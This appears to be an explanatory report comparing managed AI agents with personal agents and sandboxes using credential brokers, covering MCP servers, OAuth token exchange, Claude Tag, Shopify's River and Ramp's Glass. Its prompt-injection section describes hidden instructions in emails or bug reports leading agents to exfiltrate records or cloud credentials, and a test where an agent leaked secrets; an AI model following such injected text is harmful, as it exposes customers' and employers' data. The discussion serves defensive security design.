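# Managed access to AI agents' tools compared with giving each user the tools and credentials

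## How an AI agent uses tools, and where the tools and credentials can be kept

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and repeating until a task is done. It acts through tools, which are operations outside the model such as querying a database, running a shell command or sending an email. Many tools connect to a service that requires a credential, which is a key, password or token that the service accepts as proof of the right to act. An organisation that wants agents to use such tools therefore has to decide where to run the tools and where to store the credentials.

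With a managed agent, a central team manages the tools and credentials, and people can use the agent only by sending it written requests. A personal agent serves one person, in that person's own environment and with that person's access. Another arrangement gives each session a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's code runs with limited access) but keeps the credentials outside it. A credential broker adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never receives them.

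### One request, followed to its effect

For example, a company of 400 people might connect its agents to 12 services, including a product usage database and a customer records system. A support analyst asks an agent to look up a customer's usage for last month and add the figure to the customer's record. The analyst's own account lets her edit any customer record, but she can read usage data only for the customers on her list.

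A language model produces text and cannot query anything by itself. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, tool use is a contract: the model emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. The program on the other side of that contract is the harness, which calls the model and carries out the tool calls it asks for. For the analyst's request the sequence runs like this:

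1. The harness sends the model her message and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name of the usage query, the customer's account number and the dates.
3. The harness runs the call, or hands it to another program to run.
4. The request reaches the usage database with a credential attached. The database checks what that credential permits, then returns the figure or refuses.
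5. The harness writes the call and its result to a log, adds both to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
6. The model asks for a second call, this time to update the record, and steps 3 to 5 repeat. Once the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it, the loop stops and the analyst reads the answer.

Coding agents repeat the same loop many more times. Bolin (2026) describes the loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. In his example, the model calls a shell tool to print a project's README file, the harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, and the model continues. One turn of a conversation can include hundreds of such calls.

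The credential is used only at step 4. The model can request the usage query without the database password, and the harness doesn't need the password either if something between the harness and the database supplies it. The harness and the database keep separate logs. The harness's log contains the analyst's words and the model's calls, while the database's log names the account behind the credential and may contain nothing about the analyst.

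### Five parts that an organisation can place separately

The sequence involves five parts: the interface people use, the harness, the sandbox where code runs, the credentials and the log. They can all sit on one machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents, first kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container. Code that the model had written ran next to the credentials, and the whole session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness and the log out of the container, and put the credentials where code in the sandbox could not reach them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), customers could host the sandbox in their own network and leave the harness with Anthropic. Despite its name, the service can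 also run agents that act for individual end users.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) divides an agent into slightly different parts, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment they run in and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when the agent has more authority than the task needs and that authority spreads through tool calls. Separating E from P is useful because a tool often gets authority just from where it runs, for instance from a key in an environment variable. Moving a tool to another machine can therefore change what it can do, even if its code stays the same.

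In their plain forms, the three arrangements place the five parts as follows.

| Part | Managed agent | Personal agent | Sandbox with a credential broker |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Interface | A chat channel or form that takes written requests | A terminal, editor or desktop application | A chat, terminal or editor tied to one session |
| Harness | On the central service | On the person's machine or in their own sandbox | Inside the sandbox or, as in Anthropic's design, outside it |
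| Place where code runs | A central environment that users cannot enter | The person's machine or their own sandbox | A separate sandbox for each session |
| Credentials | In a central store, usually for the agent's own accounts | In the person's environment, for the person's accounts | In a store outside the sandbox, for the person's or the agent's accounts |
| Log | Central session log; service logs under the agent's account | Session files with the person, unless the company collects them; service logs under the person's account | Session log and broker's log outside the sandbox; service logs under whichever account the broker used |

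A product can combine more than one column of the table. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, is a managed agent when someone writes to it in a shared channel. An administrator sets the access for each channel, and everyone in the channel works with the same access, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. The agent runs code in a sandbox and a proxy supplies the credentials, so this managed agent also contains a broker. Anthropic documents that in a direct message, the same engine uses the connections on the person's own account. The broker column describes the case where a person can also work in the sandbox directly, editing files and running code there, whereas users of a managed agent can only send it requests.

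### Local and remote MCP servers

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called MCP servers provide the tools. In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application containing the agent opens a separate client connection to each server, and a server can run in either of two places.

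A local server runs on the same machine as the agent. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server takes its credentials from its environment. AWS's *MCP hosting strategy* notes that the client and local server need not authenticate to each other, and that the tools can open local files, use stored credentials and inherit the machine's network access. A sandbox on the same machine may not restrict these tools. For example, Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox to its own shell tool and leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

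A remote server runs elsewhere and typically serves many clients over HTTP. The standard makes authorisation optional. If a server uses the standard's authorisation to protect its tools, every request must include an access token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. The server returns a 401 response if the token is missing or expired, and a 403 if the token is valid but has too few permissions. Because the token works only for the MCP server, the server needs another credential to reach the usage database behind it. Designers therefore have to plan both the agent's access to the server and the server's access to everything else.

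A remote server can use each person's own access or one account that the company provides for everybody, so where a server runs does not determine whose access it uses. In Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, each person logs in to the remote connectors separately, with permissions that mirror their own.

Companies with many servers can put a gateway in front of them, a single service that passes on all tool calls and can authorise and log each one. The July 2026 version of MCP made this easier by copying the name of the requested tool into an HTTP header, so a gateway can allow the usage query and refuse a deletion without reading the message body. To allow access to one customer's record but not another's, however, the gateway or the service behind it has to check the call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

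### Prompt injection, and who can use a credential

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI observes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which is manipulating people into acting against their own interests. The attack is possible because the harness, as part of the agent loop, feeds every tool result back into the same prompt as the user's instructions. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote, in remarks reported by CyberScoop, that current models enforce no security boundary between tool results and the user's instructions.

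If the customer record includes the customer's past emails to the support desk, anyone who can email that desk can write text that the agent will read, including an instruction to send other customers' records to an outside address. The analyst, who asked for a usage figure, may never see that instruction.

Goel ran a small test of this kind on an agent built on GPT-5.1, with file, shell and network tools. Without defences, the agent followed instructions hidden in repository files in nine runs out of ten. In a separate scenario, it exposed secrets from environment variables in all ten runs. Simple defences reduced the unsafe behaviour substantially. The test shows that the attack needs no flaw in the surrounding software, but ten runs per scenario with a model that OpenAI has since superseded cannot show how often agents in use today would behave this way.

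How much an attacker gains depends on whether they obtain the credential itself or can only trigger its use. An attacker who obtains the analyst's database token can copy it to another machine and use it there until it expires or the company revokes it. If they can only trigger its use, they have to go through the system that holds it, and they can do only what that system allows, for as long as they can reach it that way.

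*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer's agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions, opens the file of cloud credentials on the developer's machine and sends the contents to the attacker. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so each step looks like an ordinary local action. In Goel's scenario of a company-wide agent, an employee without access to a code repository asks the agent for the repository's contents, and the agent fetches them with its own broader access. The employee never handles the credential. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

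Keeping the credential outside the sandbox prevents code there from reading and copying it, but the agent can still make harmful requests that the broker's rules allow. If those rules let the agent update customer records, and an injected instruction causes it to request a change to the wrong record, the broker will attach a valid credential to that request.

### The analyst's request under each arrangement

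With a managed agent, the analyst types her request in the support team's channel. The central harness calls the model and runs the usage query under the agent's own account, which is known as agent identity. The database checks that account's permissions, so the analyst's list of permitted customers doesn't apply unless the company has built that limit into the central service. The agent then updates the record and posts the figure in the channel. The customer-record system logs the change under the agent's account, so an investigator has to check the central session log or the channel to find out who requested it.

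If she has a personal agent, the harness runs on her laptop. A local MCP server reads her token from the laptop, or a remote one accepts her login, and the database applies the limits on her account. This is delegated access, which means the agent acts as her, within her permissions. A request for a customer outside her list fails as it would if she had typed the query herself. The record system logs the change under her name, and that entry alone may not show whether she or the agent made it.

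With a sandbox and a credential broker, code in the sandbox for the analyst's session sends the usage query without a database credential, and the broker checks the destination against its rules before anything leaves. In the version Anthropic built for Claude Tag, a proxy adds the credential to requests that match a credential rule, forwards other requests without one if their host is on the allowed list, and blocks the rest. The proxy carries only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS), so the company would have to offer the usage database through a web interface instead of its native protocol. The database applies either the analyst's limits or the agent's, depending on whose credential the broker attaches.

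### Attack surface, auditability and operational cost

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. Counting those points is misleading because some give access to more than others. If all 400 employees run personal agents on their own laptops, an attacker has 400 machines to try, but each gives access only to what one person can reach. A managed agent keeps the credentials for all 12 services in one central system. The attack surface also includes the emails, files and web pages that agents read, whichever arrangement is used.

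Auditability is how well someone can later establish from the records who asked for an action, what the agent did and which account it used. It also depends on who could have altered or deleted those records. The support analyst's request is auditable if an auditor could trace the changed customer record back to her message six months later.

Operational cost covers the money and staff time needed to set up and run an arrangement. It includes hosting, connecting services, renewing and revoking credentials, updating tool servers and helping people whose requests fail, as well as the time people spend waiting for the agent. For 400 people and 12 services, a managed agent with one account per service needs 12 accounts, while personal access for everyone could require up to 4,800 connections. The difference in labour is smaller than that ratio because, with the enterprise sign-in described in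 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator authorises a connector once and employees inherit access through their existing groups.

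## The case for one managed agent that people reach only by asking

Anthropic and Shopify make the fullest case for a managed agent, but their stakes in it differ. Anthropic sells Claude Tag, which it launched in June 2026 for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans and still labels a public beta. It bills work in shared channels to the customer's organisation, so it earns more when teams use the agent more. Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, built its agent, River, for its own employees and doesn't sell it. However, one of Shopify's two accounts of River appears on its careers site, where a success story helps with hiring.

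OpenAI sells the Agents API, a service for building agents. Its guide *Build an AI teammate for Slack* shows customers how to build much the same design as Claude Tag, with one bot, one sandbox per conversation thread, and shared accounts for Notion, Google Drive and GitHub. OpenAI stresses that this is convenient because nobody has to authorise each app separately. It also tells customers to connect only content that everyone who can use the bot is allowed to see.

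### How Claude Tag handles a request

In Anthropic's worked example, Jordan tags Claude in a Slack channel at 9:02 and asks what is still open before a product launch. The agent reads 14 threads and checks the launch plan in Google Drive. At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, also asks for last week's vendor quotes in the same thread, without tagging the agent again. Two minutes later the agent posts a summary with eight items closed and three open. Neither Jordan nor Sam has set up a Google Drive connection for this, and neither can enter the environment where the work ran.

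Behind that exchange, a request goes through these steps:

1. The channel's own session picks up the mention. If the task needs tools or a longer exchange, it starts a separate session in a thread under the message.
2. Anthropic's servers build a sandbox for that thread. It runs the same engine as the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
3. The agent works in the sandbox, where it can read files and write and run code. When it needs an outside system, its request goes through Agent Proxy, Claude Tag's credential broker.
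4. The outside system receives the request from the agent's own service account, meaning an account that belongs to a piece of software and not to a person, and applies that account's permissions.
5. The agent posts its result in the thread. A few minutes later Anthropic releases the sandbox, and the next reply starts a fresh one. The transcript survives, but any file that existed only in the old sandbox is gone.

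On its security page, Anthropic describes Agent Proxy's blocking of unlisted hosts as default-deny, but the defaults are somewhat looser than that term suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation on agent identity, a new environment can reach a list of package registries and developer sites before an administrator configures anything, though administrators can choose a stricter setting. Agent Proxy's rules also don't cover GitHub requests, which pass through a separate proxy, or web searches, which run on Anthropic's own servers. When Agent Proxy blocks a host, the agent names it in the thread so that an administrator can decide whether to add it.

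The agent posts in Slack as the Claude app, opens pull requests (proposed code changes) as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account in every other tool. Anthropic tells administrators to create these service accounts specifically for the agent and never to connect their own logins, because everyone in a channel can use the agent to reach whatever the account can reach.

Customers can also avoid storing keys with Anthropic. Under an option called federated agent access, Anthropic issues a signed token that lasts 10 minutes and names the customer's organisation and the agent. The customer's gateway verifies the token directly, or its cloud provider exchanges the token for a short-lived credential. The customer then has no long-lived key in Anthropic's store that a thief could take. Security still depends on the customer's own configuration. Every customer's tokens come from the same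 issuer, so a gateway that doesn't check which organisation a token names could accept another company's token.

### Scopes, channels and direct messages

Administrators set the agent's access at three levels: all of Slack, one Slack workspace, or one channel. Settings pass downward, so a channel gets its workspace's tools plus any of its own. An administrator can also group the connectors, repositories, allowed domains and instructions for one kind of work into what Anthropic calls a bundle, and apply it in many places. The company of 400 people could give its support channels a bundle with the usage database and customer records, and its engineering channels another with the code repositories. The support analyst's request would then work in her team's channel but fail in an engineering channel.

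The same service can also have different permissions in different channels. *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that has read-only access to the data warehouse from a general channel but can write to it from the data team's private channel. Each private channel has its own agent identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. The agent also keeps separate memory notes for each channel. From a public channel, it can save notes that it will read everywhere in the workspace, but what it learns in a private channel stays in that channel.

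Because access depends on the channel, an employee can have the agent read a code repository that they can't open themselves, as in Goel's confused-deputy scenario. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams. Its remedy is for administrators to set each channel's access to suit the least-privileged member. The security company Tenable examined what happens when every user in a channel shares one credential. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can give the agent work, even without a Claude account, but a company can limit use to particular roles.

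In one-to-one direct messages, the agent uses the person's own connections, and its usage counts against that person's seat. Other systems record the work under the person's name, but pull requests still come from the Claude GitHub App. A company that wants only the managed agent can turn off one-to-one messages. In group messages and channels, the agent uses its own accounts.

### Why Anthropic stopped having the agent act as the user

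An agent that serves one person can borrow that person's access. Anthropic argues that this doesn't work in a shared channel, such as when three engineers and a product manager debug a problem together. All four direct the agent, and their permissions differ. If the agent used Jordan's access in the launch example, Sam would be directing an agent that could open Jordan's documents. If it switched to Sam's access for his reply, it might lose access to the launch plan it was summarising.

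Sometimes an agent acts without a request. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes a channel where Priya posts a hypothesis about a fault and Devon posts evidence. The agent connects the two messages, opens a thread and starts investigating, though neither person has tagged it. An access rule based on the requester's permissions cannot be applied when there is no requester.

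Anthropic's other reason is that agents now work for long periods without supervision. The company estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Agents schedule tasks for themselves and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. In Claude Tag, scheduled tasks run with the channel's access regardless of who set them up, so a team's daily report doesn't depend on one employee's account.

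Logging off is less of an obstacle than this suggests. Claude Code also runs scheduled tasks in the cloud, and according to Anthropic's glossary those run under an individual user's account. Anthropic therefore already sells unattended work with delegated access. Its argument from autonomy shows only that access for long-running work is easier to manage when it belongs to the team relying on it than when it belongs to an employee who may leave. The problem of several people directing one agent is harder to avoid, because even with a longer-lasting token, it is unclear whose permissions apply to work that two people have shaped.

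### Whether the planned permission checks have shipped

In June Anthropic announced plans for two controls that would make an agent's access depend partly on individual users again. Just-in-time grants would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. User-level checks, which Anthropic calls an identity-aware overlay, would let the agent act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. At the company of 400, those checks would again limit the support analyst to the customers on her list.

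The user-level checks had not shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic states in its current documentation that the agent can still read and summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it, if the channel's connector can. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, had earlier listed this gap as a risk. Its advice that companies set up access as if the overlay didn't exist still applies.

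The evidence on just-in-time grants is thinner, but it also suggests that Anthropic hasn't released them. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, don't mention them, and neither do the product announcements up to 2 December in Anthropic's *Articles*. The release notes are incomplete, since they also omit a Claude Tag feature that shipped in September. But Anthropic's documentation on agent identity doesn't describe any way to approve a one-off extension of the agent's own access either.

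The September feature lets people use their personal connectors in a shared channel. *Claude Tag*, a reference page on the personal site of a writer named Sébastien, dates the announcement to 24 September. Suppose someone asks in a channel for a free half hour in their calendar. The agent shows them a prompt, visible only to them, asking to use their calendar connection. If they agree, it reads the calendar with their permissions, and the work appears under their name. They can choose to review every result before the agent posts it. Colleagues can't use the connection, and the agent treats their messages in the thread as information, not instructions.

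This resembles a just-in-time grant, except that the user lends the agent their own access for their own task, while the agent's service accounts keep the same access for everyone in the channel. Users can also save their answer so that the agent stops asking.

The feature weakens Anthropic's June argument that a shared channel could never give others a way into someone's private documents, because it involved no personal credentials. As Sébastien points out, personal credentials now work in channels, behind an approval prompt and a check for sensitive content. Anthropic describes that check as "a screen, not a guarantee". No setting turns the feature off everywhere, so companies that want to keep a service out of channels have to restrict its connector.

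### River, and what colleagues learn by watching

Shopify's argument for a shared agent is mainly about learning. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, a memo to the whole company, chief executive Tobi Lütke (2026) describes River, an agent that can read and write code, run tests, query the data warehouse and inspect records from live systems. Employees reach it by tagging it in a public Slack channel. It declines direct messages and suggests creating a public channel instead. Lütke works with River in his own channel, where more than 100 people follow along, add context and help with reviews.

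Lütke compares this to his apprenticeship in Germany, where he learned to program by being around good programmers. With a private agent, he writes, "the only person who learns anything is the person at the keyboard". With River, a support engineer can see how a backend engineer got the agent to find the right log query, and do the same the next day. Before making a first request, a new employee can read back through a channel to see how senior colleagues define a task.

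In a later post on its engineering blog, Shopify uses this to criticize personal agents, which it says have a ceiling. If an engineer using an agent on a laptop works out a clever way to investigate an unreliable test, the result is private and lost when the session ends, so other people's agents can't use it. Shopify instead searches River's transcripts for patterns and uses them to improve the agent's prompts, defaults and skills (files of written instructions that the agent loads when needed), without retraining the model. Lütke mentions a skill about the checkout data warehouse that twelve other teams went on to use.

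In one 30-day period, Shopify counted 59,918 River sessions in 5,170 Slack channels, affecting the work of more than 7,000 people. The median session lasted 19 minutes and included 50 tool calls. The company merged 3,536 pull requests that River had coauthored, or about one for every 17 sessions, so most sessions ended without merged code. Presumably some of those answered questions or queried data, and some failed. The figures come from a table that River writes to. They show heavy use across the company but don't measure how much anyone learned.

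The better evidence for learning is River's merge rate, which Lütke reports rose from 36% to 77% over two months with no change of model. He credits employees who noticed where the agent got stuck and wrote down the information it was missing. His explanation is plausible, but employees may also have learned which tasks to give it, and Shopify had no comparison group using private agents over the same months.

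The memo also doesn't define the merge rate, and the published counts are hard to reconcile with the 77% figure. Lütke reports that River opened 1,870 pull requests in the main repository in one week. At that pace it would open about 8,000 in 30 days, and the 3,536 merged would be 44% of them. The counts cover different periods and may include different things, so they don't refute the 77%, but they're a reason not to rely on the exact size of the improvement.

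### Aquifer, the platform underneath River

When other teams at Shopify saw River, they asked for agents of their own, to review code, run migrations and check compliance. Shopify built Aquifer so that each of these wouldn't need a new system. Like Anthropic's hosted agent service, Aquifer separates the harness from the sandbox. It has three main parts:

- The session is a permanent record of the conversation and everything the agent has done, which Shopify keeps in a database and only ever adds to.
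- The harness runs only while a conversation is active. When the conversation goes quiet, the process running the harness exits. The next message starts a new one, possibly on another machine, which picks up from the record.
- The sandbox contains the code and a shell. Aquifer can discard it and build another at any time.

The rest of the platform is a gateway, a credentials proxy and monitoring tools. Because the harness runs outside the sandbox, a command that wipes the sandbox's files leaves the agent's loop running and the conversation intact. Shopify can also change the model without touching the sandbox, and can see all of the agent's decisions in one place.

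River is one profile on Aquifer. A profile consists of a system prompt, a set of skills and extensions, a sandbox policy and a choice of default models. Shopify adds another agent by writing another profile. Its code-review agent uses the same platform, but an external system starts it, often with no person involved. Shopify was still rolling out Aquifer when it published the post, so the usage figures describe River and don't test the finished platform.

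Other companies would probably also need to do some work before they could repeat River's results. Starting in 2024, Shopify moved its code into a single repository and rebuilt its development environments so that any person or agent could reproduce them exactly. Its engineers say the move was painful and that automated testing had to grow about tenfold almost overnight, but they credit the move with making River possible.

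### Which arguments need a language-only interface

The security arguments for a managed agent mostly concern where the credentials are kept. If the agent's keys are in a central store, someone who steals or infects an employee's laptop won't find them on it. If a key leaks, an administrator only has to replace it once. Anthropic similarly argues that revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere that identity applied, which is much less work than checking dozens of user accounts.

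Any central service can offer these benefits. A remote MCP server or a credential broker can hold the keys, and the broker can serve a sandbox in which users edit files and run commands themselves. A managed agent also leaves some credentials on users' laptops. The support analyst still logs in to the customer-record system for the rest of her work, and someone who takes over her laptop can use that login.

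A language-only interface also stops people from using the agent's access without going through the agent. If the analyst could open a shell in a sandbox connected to the usage database, she could run a script without leaving a request in the conversation. With Claude Tag or River, she has to ask, and her request becomes part of the transcript. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because both agents run code when asked, so she could paste the same script into the channel and tell the agent to run it. The agent's permissions and the network rules would determine what the script could do, and they are as necessary here as they would be with a shell.

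Colleagues can learn from each other's work with an agent only if they can see it. A company could publish transcripts from personal agents internally and share skills through a code repository. Shopify already keeps River's skills as files in its main repository, where a coding agent on a laptop could load them too. River's advantage is that nobody has to remember to share. Plain-language requests also help, since a support engineer can follow them more easily than a list of shell commands.

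The learning argument therefore supports openness more than it supports central credentials. Claude Tag has central credentials but allows private channels and direct messages, so its users miss some of the learning that Shopify values. River's rule of answering only in public also makes it of little use to lawyers and personnel staff for confidential matters, which they often can't describe in front of the whole company. Shopify's two accounts hardly discuss this drawback.

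### What a shared agent offers skilled users

An experienced engineer may find a managed agent frustrating. She has to describe tasks that she could do faster in a shell, and she can't enter the sandbox to fix a small mistake. The agent has only the tools that an administrator has connected, and it can't use the scripts and editor on her laptop.

Anthropic answers that she should keep her personal agent. It recommends Claude Tag for team work, and Claude Code or Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, for personal work. For cases in between, she can send Claude Tag a direct message or lend it her own connectors in a channel. Sébastien reports that a member of the Claude Code team suggests creating a channel for one's own work, with instructions to suit. To reduce the wait for administrators, a company can appoint channel managers, who look after the credentials and plugins of particular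 channels without full control of the system.

Shopify answers that skilled users should shape the shared agent. According to Lütke, each channel can load skills and instructions written by the people closest to the work, so an expert's methods become available to everyone who asks there. He compares experts to masters in a workshop whose apprentices learn by watching. This is a good reason for the company to want its best engineers working in public, but it doesn't show that those engineers get more done that way, and some will be slower.

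River coauthors about one in eight of the pull requests Shopify merges, and the rest come from people working alone or with other tools. At Anthropic, an internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of the product team's code, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Skilled programmers evidently can do much of their work through a shared agent. But these programmers work for the company that sells it, and their share of code is weak evidence of how much time they spent or what they could have done with agents of their own. Neither company reports a comparison of the same engineers working with a shared agent and with their own.

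## The case for giving each person an agent with their own access

Most companies have already decided what each employee may read and change. Those limits, including the support analyst's list of permitted customers, also apply to a personal agent that works through its user's accounts. A managed agent with its own accounts needs a new set of permissions. *Secure User-Delegated Tool Access*, Solace's guide to its platform for running agents, adds that each action can be traced to a real person and that an administrator can cut off one employee without disrupting anyone else.

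Ramp (2026), a financial software company that built an agent called Glass for all its staff, focuses more on what people can get done. Its first design principle was "Don't limit anyone's upside". Ramp's engineers disagreed with giving non-technical staff a simplified tool with few options, as companies tend to do. They tried to hide the complexity while keeping the capability, including deep integrations, scheduled automations and work in several windows at once. Skilled users have the most to gain from this, because they can work directly in the agent's environment.

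Anthropic's main objection to agents that act as a user is that several people direct an agent in a shared channel. This objection doesn't apply when the agent takes instructions from one person.

### How a person lends an agent their access

Many services handle delegated access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to use their account in another without giving it their password. On Solace's platform, the analyst's request to update a customer record would work like this:

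1. **Sign-in.** She logs in to the agent platform through the company's single sign-on, which is one login for many applications. The platform now knows which employee is asking.
2. **Consent.** The agent has no token for her yet, so the platform sends her to the customer-record system's own login page, where she approves the access the agent is requesting.
3. **Token.** Her browser returns with a code, and the agent exchanges it for a token that works for her account and covers certain operations, known as scopes. The platform encrypts the token and stores it separately for each user and each agent.
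4. **Use.** The agent sends the token with its call. The customer-record system checks both the token's scopes and the analyst's own permissions.
5. **Expiry.** Later calls reuse the token, and the platform renews it when necessary. After 30 days the platform treats the stored credential as absent and asks her to authorise again.
6. **Revocation.** If someone revokes her access, the platform marks the stored credential as expired and stops using it. Her colleagues' tokens keep working.

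The consent step doesn't always give the user a choice. Many large companies block employees from approving applications themselves in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. An administrator instead consents once for the whole company, so the analyst never decides whether this agent should have this access.

Unattended work is also less reliable. Solace's platform renews a credential only when an agent uses it, so a nightly job can start with a stored token that the other service no longer accepts. The job fails, and the analyst has to authorise access again when she is back at her desk.

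### A token that names both the user and the agent

An MCP server can use token exchange to get the separate credential it needs for the database behind it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this process as an internet standard, RFC 8693. The server sends the analyst's token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and specifies the service to call and the operations needed. It can also send a token that identifies the agent. If company policy allows the request, the authorisation server returns a new token for the database. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

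Jones and colleagues describe two kinds of token that this exchange can produce. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the analyst, and the database can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both. For the usage lookup, a delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
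| `iss` | `company-login` | The system that issued the token |
| `sub` | `support-analyst` | The person whose access the agent is using |
| `act` | `{"sub": "support-agent"}` | The agent acting for her |
| `aud` | `usage-database` | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `usage.read` | The operations it allows |
| `exp` | One minute after issue | The time it stops working |

With both names, the database can limit the agent to the customers on the analyst's list, apply a stricter rule for agents, such as refusing bulk exports, and record both names. The analyst's original token can include a `may_act` field that identifies which agent may act for her, so the authorisation server can refuse other programs that try to exchange the token.

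If one agent passes work to another, the token can list the earlier agents inside the `act` field. The database must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, so a company can't use this list to block requests that began with an agent it distrusts.

The standard leaves many decisions to implementers. An authorisation server may issue an impersonation token even when the agent has identified itself. Revoking the analyst's original token doesn't automatically revoke tokens that a server has already obtained from it, which is a good reason to keep them short-lived.

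Two draft proposals from 2026 are meant to fill gaps in the standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user, so companies use proprietary conventions. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address the lack of common rules for preserving and checking the list of earlier agents when one agent hands over to another. A company that buys its agent and its database from different vendors should test whether the database reads the `act` field before relying on that field.

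### When a user's permissions exceed the task

An analyst whose account lets her edit any customer record might change 30 a day by hand. Her agent, following an injected instruction, could change thousands in an hour without exceeding her permissions. An agent limited to its user's permissions can therefore still do a lot of damage, especially if the user is an engineer with access to live systems.

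Supporters of delegated access can reply that the agent doesn't need a token with all of its user's permissions. To look up last month's usage, it needs to read one database for perhaps a minute. Jones and colleagues recommend limiting a token's scope and lifetime for this reason. The scopes a program requests apply at every service it lists, though, so a single request for read and write access to the usage database and the customer-record system asks to write to both. With two separate requests, the program could ask only to read from one and write to the other.

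How far this works depends on the service, because each service defines its own scopes. If the customer-record system offers only "read" and "write", scopes can't limit the agent to one customer's records. Solace's example for Power BI, Microsoft's data analysis service, requests the scope `Dataset.Read.All`. As the name suggests, it covers all the datasets the user can open, even if the task needs only one.

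Agent platforms can also make it hard to limit an agent's permissions to what each task needs. On Solace's platform, the author of a custom tool fixes its scopes, and the company deploying the tool can't change them. The company can set the scopes for an MCP tool, but it does so per tool rather than per task. Since the agent reuses the stored token, the scopes have to cover the most demanding task anyone will give that tool, so a simple lookup runs with the permissions needed for a bulk update.

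The harness or a fixed policy should also choose the token's scopes for each task before the model reads a customer's emails. If the model chooses them afterwards, an instruction hidden in those emails can influence the choice. Narrow tokens are good at preventing an agent from writing when it should only read, but much less effective at preventing it from writing to the wrong record.

### NVIDIA's and Cloudflare's designs for personal workspaces

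A company can also limit the agent outside the token. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, the agent gets a "policy-defined subset of the end-user's permissions" and never has authority of its own. A delegation record for each engagement defines the subset. Before the agent can act, three separate checks have to pass:

- The destination is on the list of places the workspace may reach.
- The credentials for that service are valid and have suitable scopes.
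- The policy permits this type of action on this service.

A credential broker then makes the call.

Checking the type of action helps where a service's scopes are too coarse. NVIDIA recommends letting agents search and read business records and draft updates, with a person reviewing any change before it takes effect. For source code, an agent can create a branch and draft a patch, but someone reviews the patch before it goes into a protected branch. The analyst's agent could look up the usage figure and prepare the new entry for her to approve. A harmful edit would also need her approval, although people who approve many edits a day may stop reading them closely.

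NVIDIA's rules are stricter for untrusted data, which must always trigger human review, even if the agent only reads it. The customer record in this example contains emails from outside the company, so applying the rule literally would interrupt much of a support team's ordinary work. The company would have to decide which outside text agents may read without review.

Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace* focuses on separating one person's projects. Each employee can have many workspaces, each with its own conversation history, tasks, schedules and event queue. An employee can start work in chat and continue it in a web application, and the agent keeps working after the browser closes. The workspace creates a temporary environment for small pieces of code and can start a container with a full shell for software development. The container gives skilled users much of what they want from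 a personal agent.

The credentials stay outside the workspace. A central portal for MCP servers attaches each user's own credentials to the agent's calls, logs those calls and offers only the tools administrators select. Administrators can build a different portal for each team, so the analyst's agent would have access to the usage database but not the deployment tools.

Separate workspaces keep one project's conversation and files out of another. If the analyst's agent saves a document containing an attacker's instruction in one workspace, it won't find that instruction in the history of the next. However, Cloudflare's design stores integrations and grants (the access a user has approved) for each user, so two of a user's workspaces may be able to reach the same services. NVIDIA's model addresses that access directly but doesn't cover how to separate one person's projects. A company could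 sensibly combine the two. Both are vendors' design guidance and include no results from companies that have used them.

### Ramp's Glass and the claim that private agents prevent shared learning

Shopify criticizes personal agents because a clever method found on one laptop stays there. Ramp had this problem before it built Glass. It reports that 99% of the company had already adopted AI tools, yet most people were stuck. Many could not get past the terminal windows and MCP settings, and the few who persisted ended up with very different setups and no way to share what they had learned.

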